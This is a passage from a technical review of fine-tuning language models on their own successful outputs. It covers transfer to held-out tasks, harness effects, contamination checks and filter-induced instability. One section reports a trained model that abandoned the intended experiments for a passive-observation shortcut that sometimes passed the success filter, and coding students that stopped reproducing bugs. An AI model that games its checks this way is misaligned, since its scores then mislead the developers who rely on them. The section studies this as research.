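Lorup's results for the 9B model fit this account. In ten of the fifteen discovery worlds, the model solved at least one test puzzle before training. After both training phases, it scored higher in all ten, by 1.4 to 47.8 points. In the other five, where it had solved nothing, training added one success in total. Most of the ten gains are small, and only two have a 95% interval clearly above zero. But if rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of ten rises out of ten would be about one in a thousand.

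The same pattern could appear even if there were enough examples, because small gains are hard to detect when the success rate is near zero. A model whose success rate triples from 0.1% to 0.3% will still usually solve none of 72 puzzles.

Rule induction, in which the model works out a hidden rule about triples of numbers, is harder to explain this way. By the last round, the model succeeded in three-quarters of its practice episodes at the easiest levels, so it had successful examples to learn from. It still solved nothing at the harder test levels. Similarly, the 27B model could already solve some of the held-out automaton puzzles but did not improve at them. Some initial success may be necessary for a gain, but it is evidently not enough.

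Schröder tested what happens when a model also learns from tasks it fails. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted the output of each one four times. If any prediction was wrong, the program entered the training set with the Lua interpreter's output. A program that the model predicts correctly with probability p therefore has a 1 − p⁴ chance of entering, compared with 1 − (1 − p)⁴ under RFT with four attempts.

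| Chance that one prediction is right | Enters Schröder's set | Would enter an RFT set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 99.99% | 34% |
| 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 90% | 34% | 99.99% |

Schröder trained new adapters on 300, 900 and 2,100 of these programs, and repeated the procedure four times. On 2,340 new programs, average accuracy was 8.3% for the base model and 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% for the adapters, in order of training-set size. Earlier, Qwen3-4B had solved far fewer programs from a separate exam when trained on its own correct reasoning than when trained on the interpreter's answers.

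This suggests that answers to tasks the model failed contain information that a success filter discards. However, both exams required the output immediately, without written reasoning. The interpreter's answers matched that format, and the model's own reasoning did not. The base model could predict the output of at least 47.3% of the 2,340 programs when allowed to reason first. Much of the gain may therefore have come from learning to answer without the reasoning the model would normally need.

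### The model learns the format or the harness

In group testing, a large gain came mostly from better formatting. Lorup's 9B model solved 15 of 46 test puzzles before training and 37 (80%) after both phases. Before training, about 27 of its attempts ended with an invalid reply. It solved 15 of the other 19, or 79%, almost the same as its overall success rate after training. The model could already choose informative tests and mainly learned to write its choices in an acceptable form.

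Formatting explains much less of the gain in the other fourteen worlds. The eleven trained worlds among them gained 3.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 5.9), and the three held-out worlds gained 8.3. Across all fourteen, the model solved about 45 more puzzles after training and had about 60 fewer invalid endings. Before training, it solved about 8% of the puzzles it finished properly in these worlds. At that rate, fixing 60 invalid endings would have added only about five successes.

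A model can also adapt to the wording of a test. In early experiments, Schröder trained a 4B model on tasks it had written itself and measured its progress with questions from the same system. When he regraded the models using a neutrally worded request, most of the gain turned out to be adaptation to the way the original questions were asked.

For agents, the harness may matter in a similar way. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) compares two models trained by SFT on office and professional tasks, each using 8,000 trajectories recorded in one harness, either Claude Code or OpenClaw. The trajectories apparently came from a stronger model, so this is evidence about distillation rather than training on a model's own successes.

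| Benchmark | Harness used in the test | Model with the higher score | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Claude Code | Trained in Claude Code | 8.1 |
| WildClawBench | OpenClaw | Trained in OpenClaw | 6.2 |
| APEX-Agents | ReAct Toolbelt | Trained in OpenClaw | 2.7 |

Each model did better in the harness it had trained in, and the gap between the models was smallest in a harness neither had used. But the tasks changed along with the harness, so the Claude Code trajectories may have been better preparation for the tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Testing both models on one benchmark in both training harnesses would separate the effect of the harness from the effect of the tasks.

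Gains may not transfer even when the harness is familiar. The 32-billion-parameter student in *SWE-smith*, trained on trajectories mostly from Claude, with a few from GPT-4o, solved 40.2% of the Python issues in SWE-bench Verified. Its base solved 7.0% in Slinko and colleagues' test. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine other programming languages. Using the same agent software, the student solved only 8.4% of them, the base solved 6.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the main teacher, solved 43%.

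After reading some of the student's attempts, the researchers suspected that it had become better at working over many turns but sometimes wrote edits with Python-like syntax, even after viewing files in another language. They did not count how often this happened. The standard prompt describes the code as a Python repository, which may have encouraged the mistake if the researchers kept that wording for the multilingual test.

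Some working habits seem to carry over between programming languages more easily. *SWE-MeM* (2026) used SFT followed by reinforcement learning to train models to manage their memory during long coding tasks. Success on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 7.3% to 19.0% for a 4B model and from 35.3% to 40.7% for a 30B model, although the trained models had only an eighth of the base models' context length. The researchers suggest that memory management transfers across languages, which is plausible because deciding what to keep depends less on syntax than writing a patch does. The results don't show how much of the gain came from SFT.

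Visible faults in an agent's behaviour can also be symptoms of a deeper problem. More than a quarter of the *SWE-smith* student's attempts on SWE-bench Verified included the same command at least ten times in a row, and a run of ten was associated with an 89% chance of failure. Changing the harness to warn the model and resample repeated commands sharply reduced repetition, but success fell from 40.2% to 38.4%. The student had probably been repeating commands because it was stuck. A drop in malformed or repeated actions after training is therefore weak evidence about what caused a gain, unless the study also reports the success rate among properly completed attempts.

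### The filter keeps lucky guesses and shortcuts

A poor method can pass the success filter. If the model learns that method, its score on the practised tasks may not drop, even as the skill it needs for other tasks weakens.

Lorup found such a change in causal intervention, one of the trained discovery worlds. Some of its questions ask for the joint effect of variables in a hidden causal system. The reliable approach is to change the variables and measure what happens. The model can also estimate the effect from passive observations, but that estimate can be wrong when an unseen common cause influences several variables.

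Before training, the 9B model relied on passive observations for 5 of 23 joint-effect questions. Afterwards it did so for 19 of 24, so it had largely stopped doing the experiments that the questions were meant to require. Someone looking only at the score would have missed this, because the model's success on the whole family barely changed, from 8 to 10 of 72 puzzles.

The shortcut spread even though it rarely worked. Observational estimates fell within the accepted margin of error on 7% to 16% of the puzzles used in development, which is close to the model's own success rate on joint-effect questions. As in the lever example, each ideal round of RFT multiplies the odds of a method by its relative success rate. The odds of the shortcut rose about fourteenfold over seven rounds. A success rate of 12% for the shortcut, against 8% for proper experiments, would be enough to explain that rise.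 Teacher episodes and chance may also have contributed.

Lorup had screened every test level and rejected any on which certain scripted shortcuts succeeded more than 35% of the time. A fixed limit offers little protection when the model itself succeeds only 11% of the time, because a shortcut far below the limit can still succeed more often than the model's attempts without a shortcut. In such cases, Lorup recommends also checking the method and keeping an episode only if it includes the experiment that the family is meant to teach.

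Coding agents can learn a shortcut from a teacher that had information the student will not have. In one *SWE-smith* experiment, some of the teacher's task descriptions included the code and output of a failing test, so the teacher had little need to reproduce the bug. On 500 test tasks that came without a failing test, a 7B student trained on those trajectories tried to reproduce the bug in 127, compared with 379 for a student trained on ordinary issue descriptions. *SWE-smith* attributes a lower success rate to skipping this step, but the two students solved 7.3% and 7.7% of the tasks respectively, a difference well within the margin of error.

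In both cases, the change in method is much clearer than any effect on success. Neither experiment included retraining the model without the shortcut to see whether performance on held-out task families improved. Systematic shortcuts could do more harm than the scattered false positives that Zhou and colleagues tested, because they reinforce the same bad habit each time. No experiment here compares the two.

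### Training removes doubt and exploration

Models that reason at length often write "wait" or "perhaps" and then return to an earlier step. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* that these expressions of doubt help a model notice and correct mistakes. Training on confident solutions can remove these expressions. The model may then do well on familiar problems, where it rarely needs to revise its reasoning, and worse on unfamiliar ones.

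DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was first tested on 100 mathematics problems that it solved only some of the time. Without a solution in the prompt, it averaged 30% accuracy and about 13,000 tokens per answer, with 183 uses of ten words that signal doubt. With a full correct solution in the prompt, its accuracy was 98%, and it wrote under 1,900 tokens, with nine uses of those words.

Kim and colleagues then used SFT to train the model on 800 of its own correct answers of one kind or the other. At test time, it had no solutions to consult.

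| Mathematics benchmark | Base | Trained on answers written alone | Trained on answers written with the solution in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 54.8% | 51.0% | 20.2% |
| AIME25 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC23 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

All 1,600 answers were correct and came from the model itself, so a success filter would have accepted every one. Training on the answers that the model wrote without seeing the solution is ordinary RFT, and it changed the scores little. The severe damage came from training on answers that the model could write confidently only because it had seen the solution. Lost doubt is therefore an unlikely explanation for why the gains from plain RFT stop at the training distribution, but it is a serious possibility when developers use hints to obtain more successes.

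The two sets of answers also differed greatly in length, which could have affected the results. To test the role of doubt more directly, Kim and colleagues penalised the ten words during reinforcement learning, even in correct answers. Responses became shorter and performance fell, although less than under training guided by solutions. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), used no solutions. It instructed models to reason without expressing doubt and trained each on 800 of its own correct answers. Scores on the thirty-question AIME24 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% (two questions) for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% (four questions) for another.

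The range of tasks affects whether removing doubt helps or hurts. Most of Kim and colleagues' experiments used self-distillation, in which one copy of the model sees the solution and another learns to match the first copy's token probabilities without seeing the solution. They trained Qwen3-8B this way on sets of 1 to 512 mathematics questions. With 128 or fewer questions, the model quickly scored well on the training questions, and its answers became up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to limit even the training score. On separate benchmarks, the smallest training sets caused the largest losses, and a model trained on the full set of 14,000 questions still did worse than the base model.

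Short, confident answers are an advantage when the test closely resembles the training, which helps explain why self-distillation looked so successful in earlier work. In the chemistry experiments, the training and test questions were of the same six types. One programming experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, with additional hidden checks in the test.

The agent experiments show little sign of this effect. Lorup's 9B model ran slightly more experiments per episode after training (3.06, up from 2.69), so it had not stopped exploring overall. Schröder's 27B model did make much shorter attempts, but he had excluded its longer successes from the training data. An agent also depends less on written doubt, because a failed command or test can reveal a mistake. In Kim and colleagues' mathematics problems, the model had to find its own errors.

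### The training was too short

Some tests may miss transfer because they are run too early in training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model had improved greatly at mathematics but only a little at programming and science, and it had become worse at following instructions.

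They then continued training to eight passes. Scores on several benchmarks outside mathematics fell at first, then rose above the base model's. Response length increased sharply and then declined. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive ideas. Later answers were shorter and more often correct, which suggests that the model had imitated the style of long reasoning before it learned to use it well.

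In the table, LiveCodeBench tests programming, GPQA Diamond science and IFEval instruction-following. Every run had 640 training steps.

| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,480 long solutions, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| About 2,500 long solutions, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
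| 20,480 long solutions, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| About 20,000 long solutions to an arithmetic game, eight passes | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| 20,480 final summaries without the long reasoning, eight passes | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| About 20,000 short human solutions of mixed quality, eight passes | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

Repetition mattered more than variety when the number of steps and the batch size were the same. Eight passes over 2,500 solutions produced better results on all four benchmarks than one pass over 20,480. But excessive training, with sixteen passes and a high constant learning rate, lowered scores on most benchmarks, including mathematics.

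The human solutions were poor training data that often skipped steps, and models trained on them showed little or no recovery even with more training. By contrast, practising the arithmetic game improved programming and science, although the game requires almost no knowledge beyond basic operations. Instruction-following fell slightly. The game's solutions contain many examples of trying an approach, checking it and turning back, and the model apparently learned to do this on other tasks.

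The benefit also depended on the model. With the full mathematics set, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters recovered less strongly than the 14B model, and a 1.7B model gained little or got worse on every benchmark. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than the 14B Qwen model but weaker at reasoning, gained less than a point on MATH500 from the arithmetic game, while the Qwen model gained almost 14. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough existing knowledge to apply a general method of reasoning in a new domain.

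The same dip and recovery probably wouldn't occur when a model trains on its own successes. Ren and colleagues started with models that had not been instruction-tuned and taught them a teacher's long style of reasoning. The early dip seems to reflect the difficulty of adopting that style, and a model's own outputs contain much less that is new to it.

The limited evidence on models' own outputs shows no delayed benefit. Additional rounds of training lowered HumanEval scores in Singh and colleagues' code experiment, and Schröder's 27B model did no better on held-out repairs after 1,200 training steps than after 57. Neither experiment rules out a later recovery, because neither trained a model for many passes on one set of its own successes while testing it on held-out families along the way.

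Too little data is a separate problem from too few passes. In Schröder's Lua experiment, the first 300 programs produced no clear gain, but accuracy had doubled by 2,100. Each adapter was trained for two passes over its data, so the larger sets also meant more training steps. A small RFT run could likewise fail to transfer because it has too few examples, and repeating them might only make the model memorise them.

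### How to tell the explanations apart

A developer can test each explanation by changing one part of the training or the test and measuring performance on the held-out task families again. If the change is to the training data, the developer should keep the number of examples and training steps the same.

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved tasks supply no examples | Replace some examples from solved tasks with correct solutions to training tasks that the model never solves | Held-out families that need the same skills improve |
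| The model learns the format or harness | Test the base and trained models on the same tasks in an unfamiliar harness | The trained model's advantage disappears, and success among properly completed attempts is no higher than the base's |
| The filter keeps shortcuts | Keep only successes that used the intended method | Held-out success rises even if success on the practised tasks falls |
| Training removes doubt | Choose equally correct solutions of similar length that contain more checking and changes of approach | Success rises mainly on unfamiliar problems, and the model corrects more of its own mistakes |
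| Training was too short | Continue with the same examples and test after every pass | Held-out scores fall or stay flat, then rise above the base's |

The first test could be misleading if a teacher supplies the missing solutions, because the teacher's methods could explain a gain. The developer can reduce this risk by sampling the student many more times on those tasks and using any rare successes. If the student never succeeds, a second control should replace the same number of solved-task examples with the teacher's solutions to those solved tasks. Both training sets would then contain the same amount of teacher data, so a larger gain from solutions to the unsolved tasks would suggest that the missing tasks explain the difference.

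## How should tasks be grouped for training and for testing?

A score on held-out families is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the developer counted as one family. A developer can make many small families, but then the training set will include tasks similar to the test tasks. Large families separate training from testing better, but an experiment rarely has more than a few. Grouping also matters in training, because a developer can balance the groups, train a separate model on each, or use a fixed budget to cover more groups instead of more tasks per group.

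### What each unit keeps out of training

A group can be as small as a single task or as large as an area of software. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted their tasks into three such areas in *One to More, More to One*.

| Unit reserved for testing | What the model may still have practised on | Number in one experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Single task | The same task with other values | 2,340 programs in Schröder's second Lua exam |
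| Template | Other uses of the same library functions | 78 in the same exam |
| Source file | Neighbouring files with the same conventions | 46 in Schröder's repair test |
| Repository | The same language and the same way of seeding faults | 2 of Schröder's 8 |
| Generator | A different puzzle that rewards the same strategy | 3 of Lorup's 15 discovery worlds |
| Area of software | The same harness and general working habits | 3 in Zhao and colleagues' experiment |

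Two reserved repositories would be better evidence of transfer than 46 reserved files, but they are too few to support a conclusion by themselves, because both would improve by chance one time in four even if training had no effect. Schröder therefore reserved files, though his protocol for real repositories uses subsystems, which are larger and keep related files together.

Boundaries between areas of software are also hard to draw. When Zhao and colleagues labelled tasks from three benchmarks, tasks from six of the 64 repositories received more than one area label. Splitting tasks by label could put the same repository in both the training and test sets.

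Tasks in different areas can also be linked. In *MetaExp*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on short sequences of related tasks, in which an agent carried notes from one task to the next. To exclude three subject areas from training, they removed every task in those areas and every later task in the same sequence, since the notes could have contained excluded material. This cut the training set from 4,956 trajectories to 3,634.

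### Near-duplicates pass an exact-match check

Schröder's Lua exams show why reserving single tasks for testing is weak protection. A separate program stripped out comments and whitespace, then dropped any exam item that matched a training program. In an earlier series, the model's own practice programs accidentally reproduced one or two exam items exactly in three of four runs, although the model had never seen the exam.

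The check does not catch programs built from the same template with different arguments. Suppose `print(string.rep("ab", 3))`, which repeats text, is in the training set and `print(string.rep("xy", 4))` is in the exam. Because the programs differ, the check leaves the second in the exam, even though a model that has learned the first has mostly learned the second.

A similarity score can detect such pairs. Each of these programs has nine distinct tokens, counting the quoted text as one. They share seven of the eleven that appear in either program, so their overlap is 7/11, or 0.64. An unrelated program, `print(math.max(2, 9))`, has an overlap of 0.38 with the first.

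In Schröder's second exam, the median item had an overlap of 0.54 with its nearest training program, and a tenth of the items had an overlap of at least 0.67. One item contained the same set of tokens as a training program and still passed the check. Short Lua programs share punctuation and common functions, so an overlap of 0.54 does not prove that two programs have the same template. But some of the doubling in accuracy on this exam probably came from programs very similar to those the model had practised.

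Reserving whole templates would solve this problem if the developer also removed training programs that fit a reserved template. For longer texts, Schröder's system merges sources into one group if they share at least eight different runs of eight words. It ignores runs that occur in more than six texts, so that boilerplate doesn't join unrelated sources. A one-line program is too short for this method.

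### Why families must be reserved before any attempt

Researchers should choose the held-out tasks before sampling the model's outputs for RFT. If they instead test on whatever did not enter training, the test will consist largely of tasks the model failed. The model's score on them could later rise just because some of those failures were bad luck. For example, a base model that solves a task half the time will fail four attempts in a row once in sixteen, and an equally capable model would solve that task half the time when tested again.

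Schröder's first Lua exam had this flaw because he built it from problems the base model had failed. After one round of training on the interpreter's answers, average accuracy on that exam rose from 1.3% to 13.0%. On the second exam, which he drew without regard to the base model's answers, the same adapters raised accuracy only from 8.3% to 8.7%.

The adapters solved a somewhat different set of programs from the base model. On the second exam, they failed 37% of the programs that the base model had answered correctly and solved 3.8% of those it had missed. Since the base model scored 8.3%, the losses lowered the score by 3.1 percentage points and the gains raised it by 3.5. Testing only on programs that the base model failed captures the gains but almost none of the losses. Schröder attributes most of the early gain on the first exam to this selection, although the two exams also had different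 mixes of templates.

For the repair tasks, a hash of each family's name (a fixed number calculated from the name) determined whether the family was used for training or reserved for testing, so the assignment could not depend on how any model performed. The agent was also not allowed to attempt reserved families when collecting training data, which kept its successful attempts at them out of the training set.

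Reserved tasks can still influence a model if the developer uses them to choose between versions of it. Zhao and colleagues picked the best checkpoint from each training phase by its score on their main test set, then reported results on the same tasks. They repeated the evaluations, which reduces the effect of chance on the scores, but they had still used those tasks to choose the model.

### Sorting software tasks into three groups

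Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether software tasks interfere with one another when a model trains on them together. They started with Qwen3.6-27B and 6,723 repository tasks with executable tests. A larger model, Qwen3.7-max, labelled each task using the repository's description, the issue text and excerpts from the correct patch and its tests. The agent saw neither the labels nor the patch.

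The labels record the purpose of a change, such as a bug fix or a new feature, as well as its scale and the repository's area of software. Zhao and colleagues grouped by area, on the grounds that it affects where an agent looks for evidence, which tools it uses and how it checks its work. A fixed rule mapped 18 of the 21 areas to three groups:

- Group A covers services, data and security, such as web backends and databases.
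- Group B covers applications that people use directly, such as websites, mobile apps and games.
- Group C covers systems, tools and runtimes, such as package managers and embedded software.

The rule placed 601 training tasks in A, 516 in B and 1,652 in C, and left 3,954 ungrouped. The main test used 618 tasks, about 200 per group, from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger and more varied changes than SWE-bench Verified.

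### The category see-saw

An overall score can rise while one group gets worse. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern the category see-saw. They measured it by comparing the overall gain over the base with the smallest gain in any group. The gap is the difference between the two, so

overall gain = smallest group gain + gap.

For example, two models might have the same overall gain on three groups of equal size, in percentage points:

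| Model | A | B | C | Overall gain | Smallest group gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +6 | +3 | −3 | +2 | −3 | 5 |
| Second | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

The overall score does not show the first model's loss on C. A small gap is not enough either, since a model that does not improve anywhere also has a gap of zero.

Zhao and colleagues trained one model on all 6,723 tasks with reinforcement learning. Averaged over 50 checkpoints, its overall gain was 1.13 points and its smallest group gain was 0.08, a gap of 1.05. So at a typical checkpoint, at least one group had barely improved.

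Much of that 1.05-point gap could be measurement noise. Judging by the repeated evaluations, a single model's score on one group varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Each checkpoint's score was the average of two rounds, which reduces this to about one point. Even if all three groups had improved equally, noise would put the lowest about 0.8 points below their average. The see-saw may be real, but this gap is weak evidence for it. The checkpoint chosen as the final pooled model had improved in every group, by 2.3 to 3.2 points.

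### Balanced training and separate experts

One possible remedy is to train on equal numbers of tasks from each group. Zhao and colleagues did this with 516 tasks per group, again using reinforcement learning. The final model gained 2.70 points overall, against 2.86 for pooled training, which used more than four times as many tasks. The balanced model's final gains were almost identical across the groups, with a gap of 0.04. But the average gap during training was slightly larger than under pooled training (1.18 against 1.05), so balancing did not clearly end the see-saw between groups.

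The researchers then trained three expert models, one per group. Each started from the base model and alternated between reinforcement learning and SFT on its own successful outputs. The table compares each expert's success rate on its own group with those of the pooled and merged models.

| Model or stage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| One model, pooled reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
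| Experts after reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 55.1% | 52.6% |
| Experts after SFT on their own successes | 57.3% | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| Experts after more reinforcement learning | 58.7% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| Experts after a second round of SFT | 59.6% | 58.9% | 57.5% |
| One model merged from the experts | 58.1% | 59.4% | 56.6% |

After the first stage, each of the three experts did worse than the pooled model on its own group, so training on one kind of software was not an advantage by itself.

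Success had also fallen on 839 (30%) of the experts' 2,769 training tasks, and Zhao and colleagues took this as a reason to consolidate what the experts had learned. Chance alone could explain most of these falls, because each estimate usually came from four attempts. Even if a task's true success rate stays at 50%, a second set of four attempts has a 36% chance of containing fewer successes than the first.

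### What the SFT step contributed

The SFT step is a form of RFT. During reinforcement learning, each expert had produced many attempts that passed the tests. Zhao and colleagues retested the expert four times on each training task, then selected more of its earlier successes from the tasks it now solved least often. This reverses the usual bias of a success filter toward easy tasks. They took four trajectories from each task solved at most once in the four attempts and one from each task solved every time. If a task had too few different successes, they repeated some.

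The first SFT phase made about five passes over 7,488 trajectories from the three experts. Average success, with each group weighted by its share of the test, rose in turn by 1.1 points in the first round of reinforcement learning, 2.8 in the first round of SFT, 1.6 in the second round of reinforcement learning and 0.6 in the second round of SFT. SFT on the experts' own successes therefore accompanied 3.4 of the 6.0 points gained.

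These figures show the order in which the gains appeared but don't isolate each method's effect. There was no control expert that skipped SFT and continued with reinforcement learning for the same amount of computation. SFT also depended on the earlier stage, because it used successes generated while the expert was improving. Successes sampled from the original base model might have made a worse training set. The researchers chose each phase's best checkpoint using the test tasks, so every phase's gain may be slightly too high.

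The results are still encouraging for SFT on a model's own successes, because the gains appeared on new tasks as well as practised ones. But Zhao and colleagues tested each expert only on its own group, so the results do not show whether training transfers between groups, for example whether practice on web backends helped or harmed the repair of mobile apps.

### Merging the experts into one model

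Zhao and colleagues combined the experts by training a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on its own attempts. For each token in an attempt, they compared the student's probability with that of the expert for the task's group. Training raised the probability of tokens to which the expert gave a higher probability than the student did, and raised it more strongly when the expert's probability was also higher than the original base model's. This stage used neither test results nor a success filter.

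The merged model gained 5.4 points overall. It kept 81% of the expert's gain on group A and 85% on group C, and slightly exceeded the expert on group B. Its smallest gain on any group was 4.8 points, about twice the pooled model's smallest gain.

The merged model also outperformed the base on other tests with different agent software. On SWE-bench Pro V2, a revised version of the benchmark, the merged model solved 86.2% of tasks, while the base and pooled models each solved 81.6%. The pooled model lost its earlier advantage over the base, perhaps because of the new agent software, the revised tasks or the way its checkpoint was chosen. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the merged model raised success from 67.9% to 71.8% (95% interval for the gain: 1.4 to 6.6 points).

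Of the 300 Multilingual tasks, 27 fell outside the only three groups that the experts and the merged model had trained on. With three attempts at each of these 27 tasks, the base model succeeded 52 times out of 81 and the merged model 51 times. This shows no sign of transfer, but a test of 27 tasks is too small to reliably detect a gain of a few points. On LiveCodeBench, which involves no repository, success rose from 82.5% to 84.6%, although differences in sampling settings may have contributed.

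It is also unclear whether grouping the tasks caused the improvement. The merged model's experts received two rounds of SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning that the pooled model did not. A fair control would give one model the same sequence of training on all the tasks, or train three experts on randomly divided tasks. Without such a control, the extra training is at least as plausible an explanation as the grouping.

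### More families or more tasks per family?

A simple calculation suggests that new families should help transfer more than additional tasks from old ones. Suppose that practising a family teaches something useful everywhere, plus habits that suit only that family. If those habits vary between families with variance a, and individual tasks add variance b, the unwanted variation left after averaging over F families with m tasks each is

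a/F + b/(Fm).

When a and b both equal 1, ten families of 100 tasks each leave 0.101. Increasing each family to 1,000 tasks lowers this only to 0.1001, while spreading the original total of 1,000 tasks across 100 families lowers it to 0.011. This calculation assumes that the training and held-out families are random draws from the same population. Under RFT, F counts only the families in which the model succeeds.

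*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to add data: collecting more trajectories on a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, and building new environments with different rules. An environment here is a simulated system with its own tools and checks, and corresponds roughly to a task family.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison uses reinforcement learning. *RLVE* (2025) describes training four models on collections of environments of different sizes, in otherwise identical setups, and testing them on 50 environments left out of training. Every model did better when trained on larger collections. Even one of these environments can generate unlimited tasks, so a shortage of tasks cannot explain why the smaller collections gave worse results.

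Other scaling studies point the same way but change more than the number of families:

- In *Agent-World* (2026), an average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from zero to 1,978. Most of the improvement came within the first 500. More environments can also bring more training tasks, which may explain part of the rise.
- *EnvFactory* (2026) compares 50, 75 and 85 environments using SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose each time, with a smaller gain at the second step. But that step added only ten environments, compared with 25 at the first, so it is weak evidence of diminishing returns.
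- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on 25,000 real contest problems with 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds. The synthetic mixture gave better results on mathematics outside the training domain. The source of the problems changed along with their variety.

In Lorup's 9B run, held-out success also changed most clearly when training expanded from 12 task families to 23, but that phase added teacher episodes and much more data. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of SFT on a model's own successes.

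*MetaExp* uses SFT, but it trains a different ability and takes its examples from a teacher. Li and colleagues built 1,000 families of five tasks each. In half of them, the tools stay the same while the data and requests change, so notes about how a tool behaves remain useful. In the other half, the sequence of steps stays the same while the subject, tools and data change, so only a more general procedure carries over. Each family must contain several tasks so that a lesson from one can be used on a later one.

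The teacher, GLM-5.2, worked through each family's tasks in order of difficulty and revised its written notes after each one. Tasks from other families appeared in between, so that the examples included notes irrelevant to the current task. Li and colleagues kept the trajectories in which the teacher completed the task and wrote valid notes, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on those trajectories. During testing, the weights stayed fixed and the model began with no notes.

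On SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the trained model at first scored 65.0%, below its base's 68.9%. After both had worked through 40 practice tasks and written notes, the trained model scored 73.5% on separate tasks and the base 66.7%. The advantage came from using experience in the prompt, and SFT had not made the model better at unfamiliar tasks without that experience. The benefit extended to new subjects, as the version trained without the three excluded areas rose from 62.7% to 72.0%.

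Li and colleagues also trained a separate model on each half of the families, one half built around shared tools and the other around shared workflows. On AutomationBench, which tests office workflows across several applications, notes added 7.6 points for the shared-tools model, 7.1 for the shared-workflows model and 14.8 for the model trained on both. The two designs may complement each other, but the combined set also had twice as many families. Training a model on 1,000 families of one design would separate these explanations.

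A direct test for RFT would train on a fixed number of the model's own successful trajectories, say 2,000, drawn from 20, 100 or 500 task families. Training steps and task difficulty would also have to match across the runs. The developer would need to find families in which the base model succeeds often enough to supply the trajectories needed.

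## How does filtering make the results unstable?

Filtering can make an RFT result hard to repeat because luck partly determines which outputs pass the success filter. A developer who samples the same model on the same tasks a second time will therefore train on different examples. Scores also vary when the training data stays the same, because training and testing involve chance too. Most of the available repeat runs measure this latter variation, which filtering doesn't cause.

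### Luck decides which families supply examples

Suppose a family has five tasks, the model succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the developer samples four attempts per task. The model would be expected to succeed once in the 20 attempts, but the chance that it never succeeds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, the family contributes nothing to training, just as if the developer had held it out.

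With ten such families, an average of 3.6 would supply no training examples. If a second developer repeated the sampling, about 4.6 of the ten families would appear in one developer's training set but not the other's. The two developers could therefore follow the same procedure and reach different conclusions about transfer.

The number of successes varies much less for easy families. For n attempts with success rate p, its standard deviation as a fraction of its average is √((1 − p)/(np)). This is 97% for the family above and 11% for one that the model solves 80% of the time. Filtering causes this variation, because without a filter each family would supply 20 outputs every time.

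Making sixteen attempts per task instead of four would cut the chance that a task family has no successful outputs from 36% to 1.7%. Capping the number of successes kept per task would not lower this chance, because a cap can only remove outputs.

In expert iteration, luck in an early round can affect later rounds. Suppose the model starts with a 5% success rate on each of two task families, but only the first yields a successful output to train on in round one. If training raises the success rate to 8% on the first family and leaves it at 5% on the second, the chance of getting no successful outputs from 20 attempts in round two is 19% for the first family and 36% for the second. Restarting from the base model does not remove the first family's advantage as long as the newly trained model generates the samples.

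### Audits and length limits change the mixture

Developers often apply further filters after the verifier, and these can remove far more from some families than from others. In the 27B model's first pass over the practice repairs, 152 attempts passed the hidden tests, but only 100 remained after Schröder's audit for exposure to hidden material.

| Repository | Practice tasks | Attempts that passed | Left after the audit | Share of tasks | Share of passing attempts | Share after the audit |
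|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `exprcalc` | 56 | 10 | 3 | 15% | 7% | 3% |
| `caldate` | 25 | 13 | 6 | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| `mdrender` | 43 | 13 | 9 | 12% | 9% | 9% |
| `graphkit` | 51 | 24 | 11 | 14% | 16% | 11% |
| `iniparse` | 61 | 18 | 11 | 16% | 12% | 11% |
| `linediff` | 50 | 18 | 11 | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| `tokenbucket` | 38 | 22 | 18 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| `ttlcache` | 46 | 34 | 31 | 12% | 22% | 31% |

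The `exprcalc` repository had more practice tasks than `ttlcache`, but after the success filter and the audit it had a tenth as many examples as `ttlcache`. The success filter created part of this imbalance, and the audit roughly tripled it by discarding 70% of the successes in `exprcalc` and 9% of those in `ttlcache`.

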